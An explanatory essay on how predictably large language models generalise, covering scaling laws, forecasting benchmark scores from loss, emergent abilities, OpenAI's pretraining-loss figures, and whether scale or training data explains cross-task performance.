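# How Predictably Large Language Models Generalise, and How Much Is Due to Scale or to Data

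## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. After training on enough text, it can answer exam questions, translate, summarise and write software, though nobody wrote separate code for any of those tasks. Researchers call success on material outside the training data *generalisation*. Larger models generalise better on the whole, but it is much less clear why. They have more capacity, but developers have usually also trained them on more text, which contains more examples of more kinds of task. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a task that no training text covers, so the question matters for predicting what the next model will do.

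### How a language model is made

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and a model might give "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, and other words the remainder. The program writes by drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A model can perform a task this way if someone phrases the task as text to continue. For example, a user can check whether a sentence is favourable by typing it, followed by "The sentiment is", and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative".

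The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, which are typically billions of adjustable numbers. In *pretraining*, an algorithm runs through a huge collection of text, compares the model's probabilities at each position with the token that comes next, and slightly adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Most of the text comes from the web, and the rest includes books, code and academic papers.

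Training that follows pretraining is called *post-training*. In *fine-tuning*, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, often instructions paired with good responses. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, people or an automatic checker score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, and less from size alone. The usual scaling laws describe only pretraining, so they cover a shrinking part of what makes new models better.

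*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) publishes the whole training recipe for a recent family of models. The 32-billion-parameter model trained first on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 100 billion more weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. Post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, came last. The earlier stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training. The second stage deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so even before post-training the model had trained on text that looks like the tasks people later test it on.

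Users can also steer a trained model by *prompting with examples*, or few-shot prompting, in which they put a few solved cases in the input, followed by an unsolved one. This doesn't change the model's parameters. Jurafsky and Martin note that even examples with wrong answers can help. The examples seem mainly to show what the task is and what form the answer should take, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability.

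### Loss, perplexity and the scaling law

Researchers measure generalisation on *held-out data*, which is text kept out of training and used only for testing. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) held out about 660 million of its 23 billion tokens. The usual score is the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all positions. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. These scores can only be compared safely between models that split text into tokens the same way.

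A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts loss, or some other score, from the size of the training run. The standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted their final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

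The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published were slightly off because their fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published plot and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2085 and b = 0.366. For 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36, or about 2.53, with almost equal penalties for finite model size and finite data. Multiplying either the parameters or the tokens by ten would lower the loss to 2.33, and multiplying both by ten would lower it to 2.13. With only 20 billion tokens, even an infinitely large model would get no lower than 2.17.

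Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. In Kaplan and colleagues' derivation, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The general-text stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took roughly 10^24, nearly nine thousand times as many.

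A developer can use the formula and the rule together to decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, which meant about 20 tokens per parameter in practice. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives the same ratio, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice still holds under various changes to the original analysis. Researchers still use the formula routinely, for example in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026).

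Two things about it matter for the argument over scale and data. The formula simply adds a penalty for size to a penalty for data, as though extra text were worth the same to a small model as to a large one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about a thousand models and found that it isn't: the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. They also found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters climbs with the budget. (Olmo 3's larger model had about 170 tokens per parameter.)

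The formula also has no term for what the tokens contain, since D only counts them. *Data composition*, meaning the sources, topics, share of code and number of task-like examples, can enter only through the fitted constants, so a developer who changes the mix has to fit them again.

### The claim in four parts

The view under examination bundles together several statements, which could be true or false separately:

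1. Scale improves *within-task generalisation*, which is performance on new examples drawn from the same task or text distribution as the training examples.
2. Scale improves *cross-task generalisation*, which is performance on a kind of task that the model was not specifically trained to do.
3. *Distributional generalisation* is predictable and limited: how a model behaves relative to its training distribution follows regular patterns and does not stray far.
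4. Data composition may account for part of the gains that people credit to scale.

Held-out loss is the cleanest test of the statement about within-task generalisation, because the test text comes from the same source as the training text. The statement about cross-task generalisation is harder to make precise, and its meaning depends largely on the word "specifically". For example, a model that nobody trained specifically to write sonnets has still trained on many sonnets.

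The fourth statement also has a stronger form. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, an online essay, describes critics who think that much of the models' reasoning is shallower than it looks, and that people are fooled because they cannot picture how vast the training data is. Scale and data needn't be competing explanations, though. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* reports that simply enlarging the model and its data lets a neural network generalise across tasks built from shared parts, as long as the training examples cover the range of tasks well enough. That result supports the statement about cross-task generalisation, but makes it conditional on the data.

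The third statement is the most ambiguous, because people read "distributional" in two ways. It can mean that a model's outputs as a whole match the distribution of its training data, errors included. If the training text gets a certain kind of question wrong one time in five, such a model will get new questions of that kind wrong about as often. It can also refer to how well a model copes with a change of distribution, as when a model trained on news articles has to deal with medical notes. Most researchers call this *out-of-distribution* performance, and Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* that studies typically judge it on a single unfamiliar dataset.

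"Predictable and limited" means different things for matching and for a change of distribution. For matching, it means that one could forecast a model's habits from its training text, and that the model would do no better than that text. For a change of distribution, it means that one could forecast how much performance drops, and that performance stays good only up to some distance from the training distribution. Evidence for one claim is little evidence for the other. It is less confusing to use "distributional generalisation" only for the matching tendency.

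### Why scale and data are entangled

At 20 training tokens per parameter, a hundred times the computation trains a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. The larger model therefore differs from the smaller one in both its size and the amount of its training text, and probably also in the variety of that text, because a longer text covers more subjects.

A longer training run can include many more examples of a rare task. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their main model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of sources in fixed proportions. That run used about 13% of the pool's code from GitHub, the software-sharing site, or roughly 18 million documents. A run of 20 billion tokens with the same proportions would use about 0.2% of it, or roughly 260,000 documents. Suppose a tester asks both models for a program in an obscure programming language. The task may be new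 to the model from the small run, while the large run may well have included hundreds of examples. The tester would record an improvement in cross-task generalisation with scale, even though the large model might only have been doing within-task generalisation.

Such examples don't have to be added deliberately. Jurafsky and Martin observe that large collections of web text are likely to contain question-and-answer pages, translations, and documents alongside their summaries, which serve as natural practice for the corresponding tasks. In the extreme case, called *contamination*, the training text contains the test questions. Outsiders often can't check what a model was trained on. Ettinger and colleagues complain that the leading open work on reinforcement learning starts from models whose earlier training data is secret, which makes it hard to tell what the reinforcement learning added.

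The entanglement comes from developers' habits and is not inevitable. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra computation into model size, and the field did so for a couple of years. The large models that Hoffmann and colleagues list from that period range from 137 to 530 billion parameters, yet none was trained on more than 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same computation as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times the tokens. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, over seven points higher than Gopher. The two runs differed a little in other respects, such as the optimiser, but it seems safe to say that crediting a better score to scale is too vague unless scale is specified as parameters, tokens or computation.

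Model size and data can also work together. The Decoder's article *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes an experiment in which models first memorised a rare task and only later began to apply the rule behind it. Only the larger models reached the second stage, and only when the task appeared often enough in the data. If both conditions are necessary, it is not clear what it would mean to give each a percentage of the credit.

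### Three senses of "predictable"

People who call language models predictable usually mean an average, such as the loss over a broad body of text, which follows scaling laws closely enough for developers to plan budgets around it. Averages over many tests are fairly predictable too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model, which reproduces the individual scores quite well. But this is a correlation across models, and either size or data could have produced much the same pattern.

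A model's score on a particular task is harder to predict than its overall loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a particular day. It gives the example of three-digit addition by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came in several sizes. Versions below 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Any one task is such a small part of what a model does that its score can jump with little change in the trend of the overall loss. Researchers still dispute how typical this is, but *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks.

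Behaviour on a given input is what the model writes in response to a particular prompt. A good average score helps very little in predicting it. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players soon found inputs that got it to discuss any subject they liked, because fine-tuning had not removed GPT-3's other abilities. Testing the model on held-out fantasy stories would not have revealed this problem.

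## Within a task: from predictable loss to less predictable scores

Loss on held-out text is the cleanest test of within-task generalisation and the quantity researchers forecast best. It is harder to forecast how many exam questions a model will get right.

### Forecasts of loss

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a single formula to the losses of models of many sizes:

L(N, D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

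Researchers estimate Nc, Dc, αN and αD from their training runs. The loss this formula predicts approaches zero as parameters and text increase, a flaw that Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula avoids by including a minimum loss, E. To use either formula, developers train many small models, fit the constants, and predict the loss of a larger model that they can afford to train only once.

Li and colleagues tested how accurate such forecasts are. In their own formula, Farseer, the loss still falls as a power of the amount of text, but the number of parameters affects both the size of the data penalty and its exponent. With the constants they fitted, doubling the text removes about a fifth of the data penalty for a model with 1 billion parameters and about a tenth for one with 25 billion, although the larger model's penalty is bigger. They measured loss in bits per character so that how a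 model splits text into tokens would not affect the comparison.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and Farseer were both fitted to small models, then used to forecast the loss of runs outside the fitted range. The largest of these runs had 25.1 billion parameters, and Farseer forecast its loss with an error of 0.47%. Farseer's average error over all the runs was 0.50%, against 2.68% for the older formula, which is most accurate near the middle of the sizes it was fitted on and less accurate at the ends. Forecasts also improve when the small models are closer in size to the target. Fitting on models of up to 1.9 billion parameters gave an error of 0.6% for models with 6.4 billion, and including models of up to 5.4 billion cut that to 0.06%.

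Losses vary within a narrow range, so even small percentage errors can matter. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by only about 8%. An error of 2.68% is a third of that reduction, and an error of 0.5% is about a sixteenth of it. The improvement in accuracy therefore matters to a developer choosing between two designs.

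Li and colleagues then trained a second set of models on a mix of English and Chinese text and fitted Farseer again. It predicted the loss of held-out 3.2-billion-parameter models to within 0.076%. The formula kept the same form on the new mix, but its constants changed. A forecast of loss therefore holds only for the training recipe it was fitted to, a limitation that loss-to-loss laws try to address.

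If the training recipe stays the same, though, the first part of the claim seems to hold for next-token prediction. Adding parameters and training text lowers the loss on new text from familiar kinds of sources, by an amount that researchers can roughly predict.

### From a loss to a mark

A mark on a multiple-choice question starts from the same probabilities as the loss, but there are several steps in between. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed these steps for five families of models on twelve benchmarks:

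1. The model gives the right answer some probability, out of everything it could have written next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss on the right answer.
2. The tester ignores everything except the answers on offer and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. The tester takes the most probable answer as the model's choice and marks it right or wrong.

For each question, they calculated how closely the result of each step correlated with the computation used to train the model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation for the loss on the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and marking the answers right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed much the same pattern.

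Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than loss because they also depend on how much probability the model gives each wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2, and the tester marks the model right. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer, the tester marks it wrong. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability given to each wrong answer varies by several orders of magnitude among cases where the right answer has the same probability. Larger models tend to give more probability to the wrong answers too, perhaps because those are usually plausible text.

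Such fluctuations don't average out over a long test. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the mark only if one of them was nearly as probable as the right answer, so there is no reason for the gains and losses to cancel.

Written answers cause a different problem. A ten-token answer might count as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently and with the same probability, its chance of a correct answer is that probability raised to the tenth power.

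| Chance of getting each token right | Total loss on the answer | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3.6 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2.2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |

If each new model is ten percentage points more accurate per token than the one before, the first three get almost no answers right, the fourth gets about one in nine, and the fifth gets one in three. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, the model at 60% per token will most likely get none right, so a chart of the results shows a flat line at zero followed by a steep climb, even though the loss on the answer falls steadily throughout.

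### How well forecasts of scores have done

Researchers can still forecast task scores to some extent, and a few groups have measured how accurately. Epoch AI back-tested such forecasts in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). The researchers hid the results of the stronger models, fitted a curve to the weaker ones and compared its predictions with the hidden results. Their data covered 36 model sizes from 11 designs, across five orders of magnitude of computation. They calculated each model's expected loss from its parameters and tokens, then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to score. Forecasts of overall performance for models with ten times the computation were off by 6 percentage points on average.

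Results for single tasks were less consistent. On BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks, the error was below 10% for more than half of the tasks but much larger for some, particularly multiple-choice ones. The difficulty with multiple-choice tasks fits what Schaeffer and colleagues found about wrong answers. If the weaker models had barely started to improve, the curve was also little use for predicting when its steep part would come.

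Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to forecast two large models' scores on individual tasks. One model had 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. For the forecast, they trained 16 small models with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using 1% of the computation that went into the two large ones. The small models had the same design and mix of training text as the large ones. The researchers first used a formula like Hoffmann and colleagues' to predict the loss on a test's right answers from the number of parameters and tokens, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into a score.

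For the 13-billion-parameter model, the team predicted a score of 51.3% on MMLU, and the actual score was 51.6%. Forecasts for three other tests, all of everyday knowledge and reasoning, were also within about 2 points. Forecasts for the remaining four missed by 6.9 points on average. The largest miss was on ARC-Challenge, where the team predicted 52.7% and the model scored 63.8%. They had overestimated the loss and underestimated the score that goes with a given loss, and both errors lowered the forecast. Across all eight tests, the forecasts of loss were off by 5% to 7% on average, roughly ten times Farseer's error on broad text, so loss seems to be harder to predict on a narrow test. The team had also dropped two other tests because the small models' scores on them did not rise steadily, so the eight were a favourable selection.

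If errors compound over two steps, it may be better to take one. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted scores directly from the training computation C, using

−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Across twelve benchmarks, the forecasts for larger models were off by about 2 percentage points on average. In a direct comparison, the one-step law had a relative error of about 2%, compared with 6% to 7% for two-step methods.

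Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a single step, but found that two steps worked better on the tests they cared about most. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the two teams worked on different problems. Krajewski and colleagues made predictions for models with at most 6.7 times the computation of those they fitted. The largest of the small models that Bhagia and colleagues fitted used about 2 × 10^21 operations, and their 13-billion-parameter target used about 200 times as many. Bhagia and colleagues also had to handle much higher ratios of tokens to parameters.

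Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, and they found that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of computation, which differs from task to task. The mix of training text also has to stay the same. When they trained models on C4, a collection of general web text, instead of their usual mix with added code and mathematics, the law still worked for general questions. On code and mathematics, the models stayed at chance even when trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, so scale did not make up for the missing data within that range.

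In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho found that 18 of 46 tasks were regular enough for forecasts like these, meaning that the score followed a straight line once the loss was suitably transformed. On some of the other 28 tasks, better models did worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. On others the score changed direction, was too noisy to fit, or showed no trend. On "breakthrough" tasks, the score stayed flat and then rose sharply.

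The same task can follow different patterns in different experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of experiments that shared ten tasks and found that performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one set and improved smoothly in the other. The experiments differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one set because those models' losses were too close together to reveal one. The held-out text used to measure loss also matters. At a given loss on web text, models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to do better on CoQA, a test of conversation about a passage, than models trained on C4. The order reversed when the researchers measured loss on programming text instead.

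For these reasons, 39% probably underestimates how many tasks are predictable in principle. An S-shaped curve fails a test for straight lines, but Epoch AI's researchers made decent forecasts with S-shaped curves. The figure is a better estimate of how often someone would find a simple trend using an arbitrary test and a standard set of small models.

Benchmark scores are difficult to predict partly because loss on general text is a poor guide to hard reasoning, particularly when models come from different developers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text, then compared this ranking with the models' scores on six benchmarks of competition mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would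 mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This is not very surprising, because post-training can raise a model's scores without lowering its loss.

Patel and colleagues then ran worked solutions, written by three strong models, through each of the 18 models. At every token, they recorded measurements such as whether the solution's next token was among the model's top guesses and how uncertain the model was. A weighted combination of these measurements ranked the models with a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks they had not used to choose the weights. In a separate experiment, similar measurements early in a training run helped forecast scores at up to 18 times the computation, with about half the error of forecasts from loss or computation alone. So a model's token probabilities can contain a lot of information about its abilities, but averaging them over general text loses much of it.

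Sometimes larger models do no better. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) had models sort news articles from AG News, a standard labelled dataset, into its four topics without giving them any examples. A model with 27 billion parameters got 89.0% right. Four larger models scored lower: 83.2% at 120 billion parameters, 84.8% at 397 billion, 88.2% at 744 billion and 87.0% at 1 trillion. Naive Bayes, a decades-old method that classifies a text by its word frequencies, got 89.1% after training on 10,000 labelled articles.

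These scores shouldn't be read as a scaling curve, because the models come from four families and differ in their training data and post-training. Each model also answered only 500 questions, so gaps of a couple of points could be chance. The 397-billion-parameter model uses only 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it isn't clearly the larger model in terms of computation. A language model with 8 billion parameters exceeded 89%, reaching 93.3% after fine-tuning on the labelled articles. This fine-tuning is within-task training in the strict sense, and here it helped more than any increase in size. My guess is that the labels depend partly on conventions, such as whether a story about a software company counts as business or technology, which a model may need examples to learn.

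### Emergent abilities and the objection about metrics

The breakthrough pattern has received by far the most attention. Wei and colleagues gave it its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates their definition: a model's ability to do a task from a few examples in the prompt is emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. GPT-3's three-digit addition follows this pattern. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers use "emergent" more loosely, for anything a model can do without explicit training. This looser sense concerns generalisation across tasks, and it can apply to an ability that improves quite smoothly.

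Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out their evidence. They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, which gives partial credit by counting how many tokens must change to correct an answer, and the scores improved steadily instead of jumping. They also generated many more test questions and found that even under strict marking, the smaller models were already above chance and improving. One would expect both results from the ten-token example.

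The early charts also had very few points. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that five models spread over many orders of magnitude can make a smooth but steep curve look like a break. They took four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, added many more models, and got S-shaped curves. Their stronger result is that they could often forecast where the steep part would come using only small models that scored slightly above chance.

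Another possible explanation, described in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, is that larger models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt, and that instruction tuning makes them better at following the prompt's directions. If so, many "emergent abilities" could be one gradual improvement that shows up in many tests.

The survey, however, disputes that the abilities disappear under a different metric, and it is partly right. Partial credit for a sum helps to show progress, but someone who needs the correct total gets little from an answer with most of its digits right. For that person, the jump in GPT-3's addition was real, however the loss changed over the same range. The objection does undermine the inference from a sudden jump in the score to a sudden change inside the model.

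Some jumps remain under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models at many points during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. They scored answers by accuracy, by the probability of the right choice, and by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a threshold. They proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

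This definition is attractive for separating scale from data, because different combinations of parameters and tokens can give the same loss. Lourie and colleagues note that several studies have found that models with the same loss tend to get similar scores, however they reached it. But there are exceptions, and the loss threshold may differ between training mixes.

Du and colleagues' metrics may not settle the matter either. Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 study found that the Brier score has the same problem with wrong answers as accuracy does, so a continuous metric can still be hard to predict. The format of the test may also matter. Bhagia and colleagues noticed that models of all sizes make measurable progress when the tester compares the probabilities of the full answers, but the ability to pick an answer by its letter does not appear until a model has several billion parameters. On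 tests that ask for letters, a threshold could therefore reflect when models learn to use them rather than when they learn the subject.

Better evidence for real transitions comes from watching a single model during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. A scoring artefact would be unlikely to appear in all of them at once. However, these changes happen within one training run,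 and they don't by themselves show that a larger model will have abilities that a smaller one lacked.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests testing claims of emergence by using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing the worked examples, and looking for internal changes that come before the visible jump. Few of the well-known examples have been tested in all these ways. Forecasting is difficult in practice when every available model scores zero on a hard problem, because there is little evidence on which to base a forecast of the score. Epoch AI's method and Krajewski and colleagues' law both need models that have started to improve on the task, and even Ruan and colleagues' forecasts used scores slightly above chance.

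### OpenAI's loss figures

In an essay OpenAI published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the company's own measurements of pretraining loss as log-perplexity, which is another name for cross-entropy loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to solve open mathematics problems.

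The total fall in loss is 0.23, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the correct next token from 37% to 47%. This gain compounds over a long text, much as it does in the ten-token answer. A typical run of ten tokens becomes about ten times more probable, and a run of a hundred tokens about ten billion times. A modest fall in loss could therefore go with a large change in what a model can do over a long piece of work.

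OpenAI's researchers could match abilities to losses only in hindsight. Pachocki associates a loss of 0.99 with fluent conversation, 0.91 with productive step-by-step reasoning, and losses below 0.8 with major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels.

The figures measure how well the models predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. It may be a good measure of later models, but a drop in loss on code is only indirect evidence about mathematics. The figures also can't separate the effects of scale and data. Pachocki attributes the steep drop in loss in 2026 mostly to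 long-term research and investment in computing, and does not divide it between larger models, more text, different text and better training methods.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal over that period, and he attributes nearly all the progress to post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pachocki says that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. Someone forecasting from pretraining loss alone would have missed those gains.

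The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the series may not correct for this. If it doesn't, one can't safely compare the early figures with the later ones. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokens and got 0.819, so direct comparisons between companies are at least possible.

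Mowshowitz also asks whether the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. Pachocki is confident enough in the link to predict further major new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

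## Across tasks: what counts as a new task, and whether scale helps

Many experiments suggest that language models can do tasks nobody specifically trained them to do, and that larger models do them better. Skill at predicting familiar kinds of text doesn't establish this, so how much the experiments show depends on what the experimenters counted as a new task.

### What makes a task new

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) write a single task as p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A system that does many tasks needs p(output | input, task), because the right output for an English sentence depends on whether the user wants a translation or a summary. In these terms, within-task generalisation means handling a new input for an old task, and cross-task generalisation a new task.

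To use this definition, we have to specify which training data counts and how to sort examples into tasks. The choice of data matters because a task can be absent from the explicit training objective and still closely resemble the pretraining text, as noted in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper mainly about AI risk.

Sorting examples into tasks isn't easy. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, define a task as a general ability that a group of datasets tests, but they admit that the groups are fuzzy. Datasets that supposedly test common sense range from grade-school science to graduate-level theorems. The researchers therefore sorted datasets mostly by the format of the question rather than the skill it requires.

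A precise claim would then be that a model does better than some baseline, such as guessing, on a task with no examples in a stated body of training data, under a stated way of sorting. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is long out of date, but researchers have tested it on three awkward cases that show how much depends on these choices. Sanh and colleagues tested wording, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported scores for the other two cases.

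| Case | Test | GPT-3's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording of a known task | Does one sentence follow from another? (nine rewordings) | About 53%, where guessing gets about 50% | Failure |
| New combination of known skills | Sums such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3% | Partial success |
| Absent from fine-tuning but common on the web | TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions | 71.2% | Success, but perhaps not on a new task |

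GPT-3 got only 58.8% with the original wording, so it may have failed on new wordings because it never learned the task well, rather than because it could not transfer what it had learned. Brown and colleagues also found it weak on a harder test of whether one sentence implies another. It seems more natural to treat a rewording as the same task and to call the failure poor within-task generalisation.

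In the second case, it isn't clear that GPT-3 had all the skills it needed to combine. It got every two-digit addition right, but only 29.2% of two-digit multiplications. A wrong answer to 9 × (7 + 5) could come from the multiplication alone, so a fair test of whether a model can combine skills has to check each skill separately first.

OpenAI had not fine-tuned GPT-3 on anything, so every task, including trivia, counts as new if only fine-tuning data matters. But Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which is the kind of data a developer would use to train a model for this task. If pretraining data counts too, GPT-3's 71.2% on trivia is largely within-task generalisation.

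Brown and colleagues tried to get around this problem by inventing tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training text. In one, the model had to recover a word from a version with a random punctuation mark or space between each pair of letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved 8% of these with only an instruction, 45% with one example and about 67% with a hundred. They inferred that it was learning the task from the prompt, which is plausible, but the examples might instead have made clear which of its existing skills to use. GPT-3 almost never succeeded at reversing the letters of a word, even with a hundred examples. Part of the difficulty is that it processed text as tokens of about 0.7 words on average rather than as individual letters.

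Brown and colleagues also searched the training data for the three-digit sums in their test and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. This rules out memorised answers for nearly all the sums. Addition may still not be a new task for the model, because the training text could contain thousands of other sums. They place few-shot performance on a spectrum, from recognising a task learned in training to learning a skill from scratch, and say that its position probably varies by task.

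### Doing tasks from a prompt

*Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, described rudimentary translation, summarisation, question answering and reading comprehension "without task-specific training". GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. On CoQA, a test of conversation about a passage, it matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the 127,000 available training examples.

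The phrase accurately describes how OpenAI trained the model, but not everything in the training text. Radford and colleagues print several passages from that text in which a writer quotes French and then gives the English, or the reverse. They thought that a large enough model would learn to perform tasks demonstrated in ordinary text because doing so helps it predict that text. On this account, GPT-2 learned to translate by predicting text that contained translations.

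Still, differences in data don't explain why the larger GPT-2 models scored higher. Radford and colleagues trained four models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same collection of text. Across tasks, scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. The larger models had no extra translations or question-and-answer pages to learn from, so the additional parameters must have helped. But they may have helped the models learn more from rare demonstrations in the text, which is different from doing a task that has no demonstrations.

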